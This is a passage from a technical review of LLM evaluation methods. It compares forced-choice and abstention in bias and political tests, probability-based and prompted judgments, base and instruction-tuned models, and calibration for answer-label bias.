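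On BBQ questions that have a clear answer, the bias score counts only replies that name someone. For Llama 3.1 8B, this score fell from 31.4 to 4.8 after tuning, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is fully stereotypical. More frequent abstention would not by itself produce that drop. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of forcing an answer. A better test would ask the same question with and without the "unknown" option.

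Dropping abstentions can bias the results. For example, a base model might give 50 stereotypical and 50 anti-stereotypical answers. If tuning changes 10 of the stereotypical answers and 30 of the anti-stereotypical ones to "unknown", 40 and 20 remain. Two-thirds of the remaining answers are then stereotypical, up from half, even though the model gives fewer stereotypical answers than before. Something similar happened with Llama 3.2 3B, where abstentions mostly replaced anti-stereotypical answers and the bias score for ambiguous questions rose from 12.0 to 15.7.

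### Political tests of current models

Most newer models answer political questionnaires when told to. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 72 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. Only four refused more than a quarter of the questions, though one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 83.6%. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also reports that political refusals were rare.

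In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reran the Political Compass test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer labels, option order and other features for each model and condition. They also reconstructed the test's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. By this formula, a model that always picks the first option scores about +4.4 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. Averaging over reversed options and labels moves that model to the exact centre.

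A score near the centre can come from a moderate model or from one whose answers don't depend on the statements. The smallest model scored as the second kind would. Most of the other models leaned left and libertarian on average. Option order and label preferences are unlikely to explain that lean, though the exact position depended on the instruction, the language and the answer format. Letting the model reply freely and then classifying the reply also shifted the position, but only 12 pairs of prompts per model matched closely enough for a direct comparison.

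Barmettler found that models' political lean depends on what the questions are about. On the questionnaire, models tended to agree most with left-wing parties. When eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. Both tests forced a choice, so the forced format alone cannot explain the difference. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a specific bill has costs.

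Two of the eight models voted "no" on most of the referenda, Grok 4.20 on 94% and Mistral Large on 83%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals about equally often. Barmettler calls this aversion to change. But "no" always keeps things as they are, as in the omission-bias scenarios, so the models may just favour the word. Mistral's share of "yes" votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, which makes a general aversion to change less likely.

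### Does forcing reveal a leaning or create one?

Some of the studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed treat forcing as a way to reveal a model's inherent biases. On this view, a chat model has learned to answer political questions politely, and the forced answer shows which side it would otherwise favour. The results of Jeong and colleagues fit this view, as does *PoliticsBench* (2026), in which seven of eight models leaned left in role-play over several turns rather than on a questionnaire.

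In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) argues that the left lean in earlier studies may be a product of the forced-choice format, which does not allow a balanced answer. Tam had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences, many of them political. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the tuned model described the policy neutrally. The tuned model was similarly balanced on the other political prompts. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) likewise objects that a questionnaire records a model's forced answer as its preference.

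Tam's experiment also offers some support for the first reading. The tuned model still represented the difference between Democratic and Republican language internally, and amplifying that difference made its text more partisan. But a model can be able to write for either party without favouring one.

If forcing reveals a leaning, the forced answers should predict what the model does when it isn't forced to choose, such as which side gets the stronger arguments in a reply presented as neutral. They should also favour the same side under different forcing prompts and reverse when the evaluator negates the statement. If forcing creates the leaning, the answers should change with the forcing prompt or keep the same label when the statement is negated, and they should predict little about the free replies. A direct test would use only statements on which a model declines to choose. It would force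 an answer to each statement and its negation, then have readers who haven't seen those answers judge which side the unforced replies favour.

The average left-libertarian lean on abstract statements has persisted across changes of wording, order and model generation, so forcing an answer probably does more than produce noise. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably defends the fixed format as a consistent basis for very large comparisons. But in 2024, two models reversed their position on about a third of the statements when they wrote free text, and on referenda the average lean changed too. A forced answer to a single statement is therefore weak evidence of what the model would argue in free text.

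### Refusals and "it depends" as answers

One way to keep refusals in the data is to model them separately. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let models reply freely to 105 political prompts, and another model sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The first stage of their analysis estimates the probability that a model declines a question:

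P(declines) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's position on the underlying scale, β is the position at which the model is as likely to decline as to answer, and α sets how sharply the question separates models on either side of that point. The second stage estimates political lean from the remaining answers. The two ordinary models in the study, ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, often avoided the questions instead of showing a clear bias. Both are old or small, so this finding may not hold for current models, but measuring refusal separately from political lean is useful for any model.

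A simpler precaution is to calculate how much the refusals could change the result. Mistral Large refused 42% of the Romansh referendum questions, and 82% of its remaining votes were "yes". Counting every refusal as a "no" would lower the "yes" share to 48%, and counting every refusal as a "yes" would raise it to 90%. Reporting only the 82% hides this range. Replacing refusals with the midpoint of the scale, as Barmettler did for missing questionnaire answers, allows a score to be calculated but counts each refusal as a moderate answer.

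Refusals also vary with the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions in German when the prompt included only a short summary, and 13% when it included the full official booklet. An instruction in the system prompt can also remove refusals. A refusal rate, like a forced answer, therefore describes a model only under the conditions tested.

For concept judgments, "it depends" may be the best answer. Asking what "agent" means arguably shows a better understanding of the thermostat question than picking A. Evaluators can ask the question in open-ended form before forcing a choice, and record whether the first reply was a verdict, a conditional verdict, an account of both sides or a refusal to answer. They can also add "it depends" to the options, although Wachter and colleagues warn that a neutral middle category is ambiguous and does not replace an explicit option not to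 answer.

An extra option can introduce its own response bias, because a cautious model may choose "it depends" for everything. The BBQ questions with clear answers help catch this, since "unknown" is wrong there. For judgments about agency, clear cases such as an adult human and a pebble can serve as the same check.

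## Choosing the better sentence: asking the model compared with reading its probabilities

An evaluator can avoid refusals and answers like "it depends" by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, since the model assigns some probability even to sentences it would refuse to discuss. Linguists have compared this method with direct questions in detail, mostly on grammar, where there is usually an agreed correct answer.

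### Two measurements of one pair

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For the direct measurement, they calculated the string probability of each sentence and counted the model as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. They also asked the model for its judgment, either by showing it one sentence and asking whether it was good English, yes or no, or by showing it both and asking which was better, 1 or 2.

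The study tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 series. Besides grammar, the tests covered predicting the last word of a sentence and judging plausibility (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview). With few exceptions, reading the models' probabilities was at least as accurate as asking them. When asked, models did better with both sentences in view than with one at a time. The less a task resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers tended to correlate with the probabilities.

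Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, since it may have the knowledge but fail to use it when answering. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects this distinction for language models and holds that their errors directly reflect their competence.

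Response bias may explain part of the gap on the yes/no questions. Hu and Levy scored each sentence separately, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get 50% accuracy, even if it gave "yes" a much higher probability for the grammatical sentences.

### The extra demands of a question

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed an idea from developmental psychology. A child may have an ability but fail a test of it because the test also requires understanding an odd question or remembering several things at once. Similarly, a model asked which sentence is better must interpret the question, compare the sentences and translate the result into "1" or "2". Hu and Frank predicted that these demands would hurt weaker models most.

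Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The advantage of direct measurement over prompting generally shrank as models grew, on both word prediction and grammar. It also shrank during the training of OLMo 7B, whose directly measured word prediction levelled off early while its prompted predictions kept improving. Some model families barely exceeded chance at any size when asked about grammar, so their gap had little room to shrink. Hu and Frank used only one question wording per task and tested no instruction-tuned models.

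*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested the base and tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters on pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". On pairs of this kind, where both participants are living beings, sentence probabilities favoured the more plausible version 71% to 82% of the time across all six models. Tuning left this accuracy unchanged or lowered it slightly. People's ratings favoured the plausible version in 95% of the pairs.

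Asking the models gave much less consistent results than reading their probabilities. The tuned Mistral model chose correctly 84% of the time when asked which sentence was more plausible, compared with 73% when its probabilities were used. But its accuracy was only 61% when it rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the other two models performed at chance on the question that worked for Mistral.

### What a sentence's probability mixes together

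Probabilities have faults of their own. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) describe a sentence's probability as the product of two influences, what someone wants to say and whether they say it grammatically:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the sentence, m is a possible message, and g records whether the speaker follows the grammar. The sum is over all messages and both values of g. An ungrammatical sentence can have a higher probability than a grammatical one if its message is more common. For example, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

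In a well-matched pair, the message is nearly the same in both sentences, so the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. The formula shows that a grammatical sentence about something rare can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something common. A model can therefore have grammatical knowledge even if no single probability threshold separates all good sentences from all bad ones. Some critics disagree, arguing that a model with real grammatical knowledge should have such a threshold and so should not need matched pairs.

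Concept judgments, unlike grammaticality judgments, test the message itself. "An iguana basks in the sun" and "A trolley basks in the sun" are both grammatical, so any difference between them comes from their messages. However, people tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows, so a true message can still be improbable.

Another problem is that the same idea can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can win. Their correction divides out how probable each answer is without the question:

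score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral lead-in)

The lead-in is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". In an invented example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000002 after the lead-in alone. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 100. For "puddle", the corresponding probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0002, which give a score of 5. "Whirlpool bath" is chosen, although it is the less probable answer after the question, because the question raised its probability by a larger factor.

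For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens raised it to 77.2%. An evaluator without an answer key would not know which correction to trust. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) adds that competition from unlisted wordings cannot have changed the choice if their combined probability is less than the gap between the two leading options.

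Holtzman and colleagues also describe how to avoid the competition by scoring the same words every time and varying what comes before them. When GPT-3 scored explanations for why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although the explanations are almost equally good. When each explanation came first and the model scored "the bar closed" after it, the log-probability was about −12 in both cases.

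### Sentence stress: why asking sometimes wins

Pasternak compared the methods on 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The test had 282 pairs in which the right choice depends on the context. For example, if Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend, and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Each pair appeared with stress marked in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

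For the forced choice, the model saw the context and both sentences, labelled A and B, in both orders. Pasternak counted a pair as correct if:

log P(A | good sentence is A) + log P(B | good sentence is B) > log P(B | good sentence is A) + log P(A | good sentence is B)

The left side sums the support for the good sentence over the two orders, and the right side does the same for the bad one, so a constant bias toward option A cancels. This is the reversal product from the work on option order, written with logarithms.

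The yes/no version showed the model one sentence at a time. The model was scored as correct on a pair if the log-probabilities of the two right answers ("yes" for the good sentence and "no" for the bad one) had a higher sum than those of the two wrong answers. A model that favored "yes" for both sentences could still be scored as correct if it favored "yes" over "no" more strongly for the good one.

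String probabilities beat chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones they also beat both forced-choice and yes/no questions. Forced choice improved with model size and produced the three best results: 95.3% and 91.7% for Gemma 4 31B with two different prompts, and 91.3% for Qwen3.5 27B. It was significantly more accurate than string probabilities in five of the 34 model-prompt combinations. Yes/no questions generally did worse than forced choice. A constant lean toward "yes" or "no" cannot explain the difference, because the scoring cancels it.

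Pasternak attributes the forced-choice wins to the fact that chat models rarely put a word in bold or capitals without a reason in the conversation. Both sentences are therefore improbable as replies, which makes comparing their probabilities noisier. In a forced choice, the odd formatting is part of the input, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have written it. Seeing the sentences side by side also makes clear that the question is about where the stress falls.

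If this is right, stranger formatting should lower accuracy more for string probabilities than for forced choice. Pasternak tested this by marking the stressed word with random strings of punctuation instead of capitals and bold type. Accuracy fell for both methods, but less for forced choice, even after adjusting for each method's starting accuracy. The number of combinations in which forced choice was significantly better rose from five to twelve. These results support the explanation well, but they all come from one linguistic phenomenon.

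Other studies give mixed results on how much the wording of the question matters. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". Asking the model was generally more accurate than reading its probabilities, but none of the three prompts was consistently best. Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, found that the prompting strategy made little difference on 150 sentence pairs. The models matched human judgments better on word forms and sentence structure than on items that depended more on meaning, so they may match human judgments less well in studies of concepts.

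### Ninety-five models and ten datasets

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compared asking the model with reading its probabilities on factual and reasoning questions. The study tested 95 open models, base and tuned, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets.

For the probability measurement, another model turned every option into a statement. "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" became "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by one of the answers. The model under test never saw the question or the other options. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each statement and took the lowest as the model's choice:

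perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens, and a lower perplexity means the tokens were more probable on average. For the other measurement, the model was given the question with its lettered options and had to reply with a letter.

Accuracy measured by statement probability rose slowly with model size, and tuning hardly changed it. Prompted accuracy started lower, rose steeply and ended far higher. It overtook accuracy by statement probability at a much smaller size in tuned models than in base models. Bondielli and colleagues infer that tuning mostly improves how well a model turns its existing probabilities into answers, and changes the probabilities themselves less.

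The scoring may have contributed to statement probability's early advantage. Ranking statements always yields a choice, whereas the researchers marked a prompted reply wrong if it had no single clear answer, and base models tend to give more such replies. Statement probability may have levelled off partly because the researchers didn't correct for how common each answer's wording is. In most models the two leading statements had almost the same perplexity, so small differences in wording could decide the result.

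In a control experiment on 51 models, the researchers showed each model the question and all the options, then scored the probability of each option. Accuracy measured this way rose with model size about as steeply as prompted accuracy did. The important difference behind the main finding may therefore be whether the model sees the question and the alternatives, rather than whether it is judged by probabilities or answers, since prompted accuracy can also be computed from probabilities. Seeing the question and the alternatives is also part of Pasternak's explanation for the success of forced choice.

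### Do the answers report the probabilities?

Linguists treat a person's judgment that a sentence sounds wrong as a report on the knowledge that person uses in speaking. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models' answers are also reports on the knowledge the models use to produce language. They gave 21 open models 1,048 minimal pairs and calculated two scores for each pair. The direct score is the log-probability of the first sentence minus that of the second. The answer score is half the difference between the two sides of Pasternak's formula, so it also balances the order of the sentences.

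Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when their probabilities were read directly, and larger ones were more accurate when asked. But the two methods often failed on different pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. A corrected agreement of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. Two accurate methods can therefore agree on most pairs even when their errors are only weakly related.

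Any two competent models have learned much the same grammar, so a model's answers could correlate with its own probabilities without drawing on them. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models, including some that differed from it only in their random starting point. If the answers drew on the model's own probabilities, they should have matched those better than the probabilities of these near-identical models. They didn't, and on the pairs that the models disagreed about, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

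This is weaker evidence against self-report than it may seem, because the twins were very alike, and the more alike two models are, the smaller any advantage for a model's own probabilities can be. In a second experiment, the models chose between continuations of nonsense sentences and random word sequences, which had no right answer that could make them agree. A model's own probabilities again had no advantage. The researchers acknowledge that larger or closed models might behave differently.

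### An iguana, a trolley and a thermostat

The two methods may disagree for at least three reasons. Asking may understate what a model knows, because answering a question is itself a task the model can fail at. Probabilities may also understate it, since they depend partly on wording, style and what people bother to write. Finally, the methods may measure different abilities. Pasternak compares string probability to producing language and prompting to understanding it, and suggests that neither is the "true" measure.

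Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, offer a probability test for concepts that avoids some of the wording problems. They scored the same property after two different nouns. For the iguana, the comparison is:

log P("basks in the sun" | "An iguana") > log P("basks in the sun" | "A trolley")

The scored words are identical, so their length and general frequency cancel out, as in the closed bar example. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) turned pairs from this collection into questions, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and the same question about a trolley. They corrected the answers for a general bias toward "yes" or "no".

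If a small model gives the phrase a far higher probability after "An iguana" but answers "no" to both questions, the first reading is the most likely. The evaluator can check whether the model at least gives "no" a lower probability for the iguana. If a large tuned model answers both questions correctly but gives the phrase nearly the same probability after both subjects, the second reading is more plausible, since few people write about iguanas or trolleys basking.

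A clear difference in probability doesn't prove that a model has a concept, because words like "iguana" and "sun" may simply occur together in many texts. Misra and colleagues tested 22 older models and found that accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the two nouns were similar, as with "robin" and "penguin" for "can fly". They also tested invented animals, stating that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and checking which one the models judged able to fly. When the sentence about the dax came just before the conclusion, the larger text-generating models did worse than chance.

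The thermostat example fits the third reading. A model might consistently give "is an agent" a higher probability after "A thermostat" than after "A pebble" and still answer "no" when asked whether a thermostat is an agent. The two results are compatible because the probabilities only rank the objects, and no probability threshold determines which of them count as agents. The ranking can also mix up different senses of a word, since "is an agent" may be most probable after "A broker", whereas a question can specify which sense is meant. Asking is therefore closer to what the evaluator wants to know if the model is large enough to handle the question. For a small base model, the ranking may be the only usable evidence.

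## The same questions put to base and instruction-tuned models

A base model works best when given a text to continue, and an instruction-tuned model when asked a question in its chat template. This makes it hard to isolate how tuning changes a model's judgments. If both versions get the same plain text, the tuned one is tested outside the format used in its tuning. If each gets its own format, a difference in their answers could come from either the tuning or the prompt.

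### When the prompt changes with the model

Many comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models change the prompt format along with the model. Bondielli and colleagues found that asking models for a judgment starts to help at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base ones, but they gave the tuned models a direct question and the base models a statement to complete. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B on introspective questions. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's answers and in under 9% of the base model's. But the base model produced gibberish when its prompt contained the chat template, so the researchers gave it plain text, and they acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template.

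The prompt can even decide which version wins. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), tuned models did better on school mathematics problems when the prompt included solved examples. Without examples, the tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 32.7% below its own base. (The two versions also used different methods for choosing their output, so even this comparison isn't clean.)

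*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how well Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ordering of pairs. The tuned version agreed more than the base version at every size, both when all the models got plain text and when they all got the chat template. But for two of the tuned models, the margins were much larger with the template.

### Crossing the model with the format

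The remedy is to give both formats to both versions. Suppose an evaluator does this with a set of questions like the thermostat one and gets these invented shares of "yes":

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 55% |
| Tuned model | 50% | 25% |

Someone who gave each version only its usual format would compare 60% with 25% and credit tuning with a drop of 35 points. With all four results, we can split the drop into two steps:

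(tuned, chat − base, plain) = (tuned, plain − base, plain) + (tuned, chat − tuned, plain)

−35 = −10 + (−25)

Changing the model while keeping the text the same accounts for 10 points of the 35-point drop, and adding the template accounts for the other 25. If we add the template first, it accounts for 5 points and changing the model accounts for 30. This example has no single "effect of tuning", because tuning has a much larger effect with the template than without it.

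Shapira and colleagues used this crossed design on 120 pairs of models from 23 families. (*As a Language Model* (2026) uses the same design to study how models talk about themselves.) They used 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. Players decided whether to accept a division of money, buy a product on the seller's word, or accept a price, or they chose moves in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt gave the rules and the history so far, and ended partway through a line of structured data, just before the decision. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each permitted word at that point and correlated these probabilities with people's decisions. The version with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor in its pair.

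| Format for the base model | Format for the tuned model | Base wins per tuned win |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Chat template | 9.7 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 5.0 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 5.3 |

The base models won easily in all three rows, so the formats cannot be the main reason for their lead. The size of the lead is less certain. Shapira and colleagues dropped pairs in which either model put little probability on the permitted words, and pairs in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. Different pairs were presumably dropped in different formats, which makes the three ratios hard to compare. Without filtering, the ratio in the first row is 3.8.

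Base models did well with a template that made Qwen3-1.7B-Base write gibberish in another task. Here they had to supply only one word, and the unfinished line of data showed what kind of word it should be.

A constant bias toward "accept" has little effect on a correlation, so these results show how well a model's probabilities follow the situation but little about its response bias. Overconfidence could also lower a tuned model's correlation, because probabilities that are nearly all 0 or 1 barely distinguish the cases in between. But it would rarely make a correlation negative, as happened in the bargaining game, where Llama 3 70B's correlation was 0.35 before tuning and −0.36 after.

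### Rewordings, and the cases where tuned models won

Shapira and colleagues also tried 14 formulations of the prompt, counting the original. Some cast the model as an expert, a selfish player or an outside observer. Across the ten that gave enough usable data, base models won 959 of the 1,003 comparisons with tuned models. When the prompt explicitly asked what a participant had decided, base models won by 105 to 3, which suggests that the tuned models didn't lose just because they were making their own decisions instead of predicting a person's.

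The formulations that failed are a warning about answer prefixes. When the researchers replaced the unfinished line of data with "Answer:", the probability that base models put on the permitted words fell from about 90% to under 10%. The same prefix is common at the end of quiz-style prompts, where a lettered list of options comes just before it. After a long dialogue about money, a base model has much less reason to expect "accept" or "reject" next. (The prefix also ended in a space, which may not have helped, since a word's token usually includes the space before it.)

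Tuned models won by 57 pairs to 14 on games that people played only once, and by 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries. In the bargaining game, they won by 61 to 32 in the first round but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round on.

The researchers suggest that tuning moves a model's predictions toward what people ought to do, which makes them more accurate when people behave as the theory recommends but less accurate once people start to retaliate or bear grudges. In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their average correlation with it was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's own choices. If tuning had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse on all the tasks. But one-shot games are standard textbook material, so tuning may instead have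 reinforced textbook answers without giving the models any general preference for norms.

### False beliefs: a retest in the chat format

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same plain text to all 41 models, both base and tuned. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and they compared the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word. In other versions, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so "fridge" is correct.

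The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, the best model reached 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the base models. This gap may reflect which models were in each group rather than tuning, because the base group included the Pythia models, which have no tuned versions in the study. When the researchers took account of model size and the amount of training text, only size clearly predicted accuracy.

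Plain text might have lowered the tuned models' accuracy, so Trott and colleagues retested those 21 models using each one's chat template. They also added the question "Where does David think the wine is?" and began the reply with "David thinks the wine is in the". Average accuracy rose to 62%, but the best models did not improve. The shared prompt had apparently lowered the tuned models' accuracy by two or three points, which could change the result of a close comparison with base models but is far smaller than the gap between the tuned models and people. The retest covers only some combinations of model and prompt, since it added the template and the question together and left out the base models.

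In this study, both models and people favored the wine's original location more after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". The effect in people was about as large as the average effect across models, so it was not a fault in the models. "Thinks" may suggest that the belief is false, in which case the two wordings differ slightly in meaning.

### How much of the gap is label bias?

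Bhatt and Ivanova measured response bias separately from accuracy in six matched pairs from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Besides the questions about iguanas and trolleys from COMPS, they used three other sets of yes/no questions, two sets on whether one sentence follows from another, and MMLU. In every set, each answer was correct equally often. They could therefore measure bias as the total variation distance between the answers a model gave and an even spread:

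TVD = ½ × Σ |G(x) − M(x)|

G(x) is the share of questions whose correct answer is x, and M(x) is the share to which the model answered x. A TVD of 0 means the shares match. For balanced yes/no questions, TVD is the distance between the model's share of "yes" answers and one half. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a TVD of 0.185 on COMPS, so it gave one of the two answers to 68.5% of the questions. The tuned version had a TVD of 0.036, a split of about 54 to 46. The models in the study generally leaned toward "no" on yes/no questions.

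To correct the bias, Bhatt and Ivanova take a calibration set of about 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer. They average the log-probability of each answer over that set, then subtract the averages from the log-probabilities on every other question:

corrected score(x) = log p(x | question) − average log p(x)

In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a log-probability of −1.2 and "no" −0.5 when asked whether an iguana basks in the sun. For a trolley, it gives "yes" −2.0 and "no" −0.2, so it answers "no" both times. Subtracting calibration averages of −1.6 for "yes" and −0.35 for "no" gives corrected scores of 0.4 and −0.15 for the iguana, and −0.4 and 0.15 for the trolley. The corrected answers are "yes" for the iguana and "no" for the trolley, a distinction that the model's bias toward "no" had hidden.

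The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on the four yes/no sets, with two solved examples in the prompt.

| Questions about | Base | Tuned | Base, corrected | Tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 78.8% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | 59.0% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | 79.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations (EWoK) | 65.9% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |

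Before correction, the tuned version led by between 4.6 and 27.6 points. After correction, the two versions were within 3 points on every set, and the base version was slightly ahead on COMPS. On COMPS, then, tuning had mostly removed a bias toward one answer and had added little or no knowledge. On MMLU, by contrast, the models had little letter bias to begin with, and the tuned version kept its lead of several points. These figures come from one pair of models, and the prompts were plain text, so the tuned version might have done better in its own format.

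This result seems to contradict Cheung and colleagues' finding of a strong yes-no bias in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 and none in the base version. But the type of question matters, and they used moral dilemmas, while most of the questions here have clear answers.

### Calibrating without an answer key

Contextual calibration is one of two older methods that don't require known answers. It replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and treats the resulting answer probabilities as the model's bias. It then divides the answer probabilities for real questions by these. On COMPS this raised the base model's accuracy by 6.9 points, nearly as much as Bhatt and Ivanova's correction. On MMLU it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points. The letter a model favours after an empty question may differ from the one it favours after a real question.

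Like Bhatt and Ivanova's method, batch calibration subtracts the average over real questions, but it doesn't check that the correct answers are balanced. It gained 8.5 points on COMPS, slightly more than their method, which is unsurprising because the test itself was balanced.

Nobody can guarantee this balance for concept judgments. Suppose the calibration set consists of 100 household devices, and a model treats almost none of them as agents. Its average log-probability for "no" will be high as a result, and subtracting that average will remove the model's judgment along with any bias. The corrected answers will then classify roughly half of the devices as agents. Bhatt and Ivanova balance their calibration set to prevent this, which requires knowing which questions deserve a "yes".

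Pairing each question with its opposite, as Huang did for the dilemmas, would balance the set without an answer key. The correction would then depend on the pull toward "no" being equally strong in both wordings.

A correction developed for one set of questions, prompt or model rarely works on another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By this strict test, 21.9% of transfers between sets of questions succeeded, but only 10.4% of transfers between prompts or between models of the same family did. On average, moving a correction to another model or prompt did not improve accuracy and made the bias slightly worse.

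The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, leans heavily toward one answer on COMPS, while the tuned version hardly leans at all. Subtracting the base version's averages from the tuned version's scores would make those scores lean the opposite way. Changing the prompt can also make the correction wrong, for instance if different solved examples make "yes" more likely. An evaluator who compares base and tuned models therefore has to estimate each model's bias separately, using the prompt that model will receive.

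### Does a model spread its answers as people do?

Researchers who use language models to simulate surveys want a model's repeated answers to a question to divide roughly as people's answers do. Instruction tuning tends to make the match worse.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, started with a simpler test. They asked models to pick one option at a time according to stated odds, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. The error is again a total variation distance, here between the model's answers and the stated odds. After instruction tuning, the average error over five such tasks rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. On the 70/30 choice, though, the tuned Llama was more accurate than its base.

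For OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at each step of its training, Jang and colleagues could follow the error through post-training:

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example replies | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

The confound is present here too, because the base models got three solved examples as plain text and the tuned ones got the chat template with no examples. It can't explain the growth between the later stages, which all come after the change of format. To deal with the first step, the researchers blended the weights of the two versions:

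weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned one, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning. Every blend got the same plain prompt with solved examples. As α went from 0 to 1, the error for OLMo-2 after its first stage rose from 0.236 to 0.317, almost as much as it had with separate prompts, and it reached 0.410 at 1.25. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 to 0.459, about three-quarters of the increase with separate prompts. So the prompt format accounts for some of the difference in Qwen2.5 and very little in OLMo-2. Further training on code, which involves no instructions, did not increase the error.

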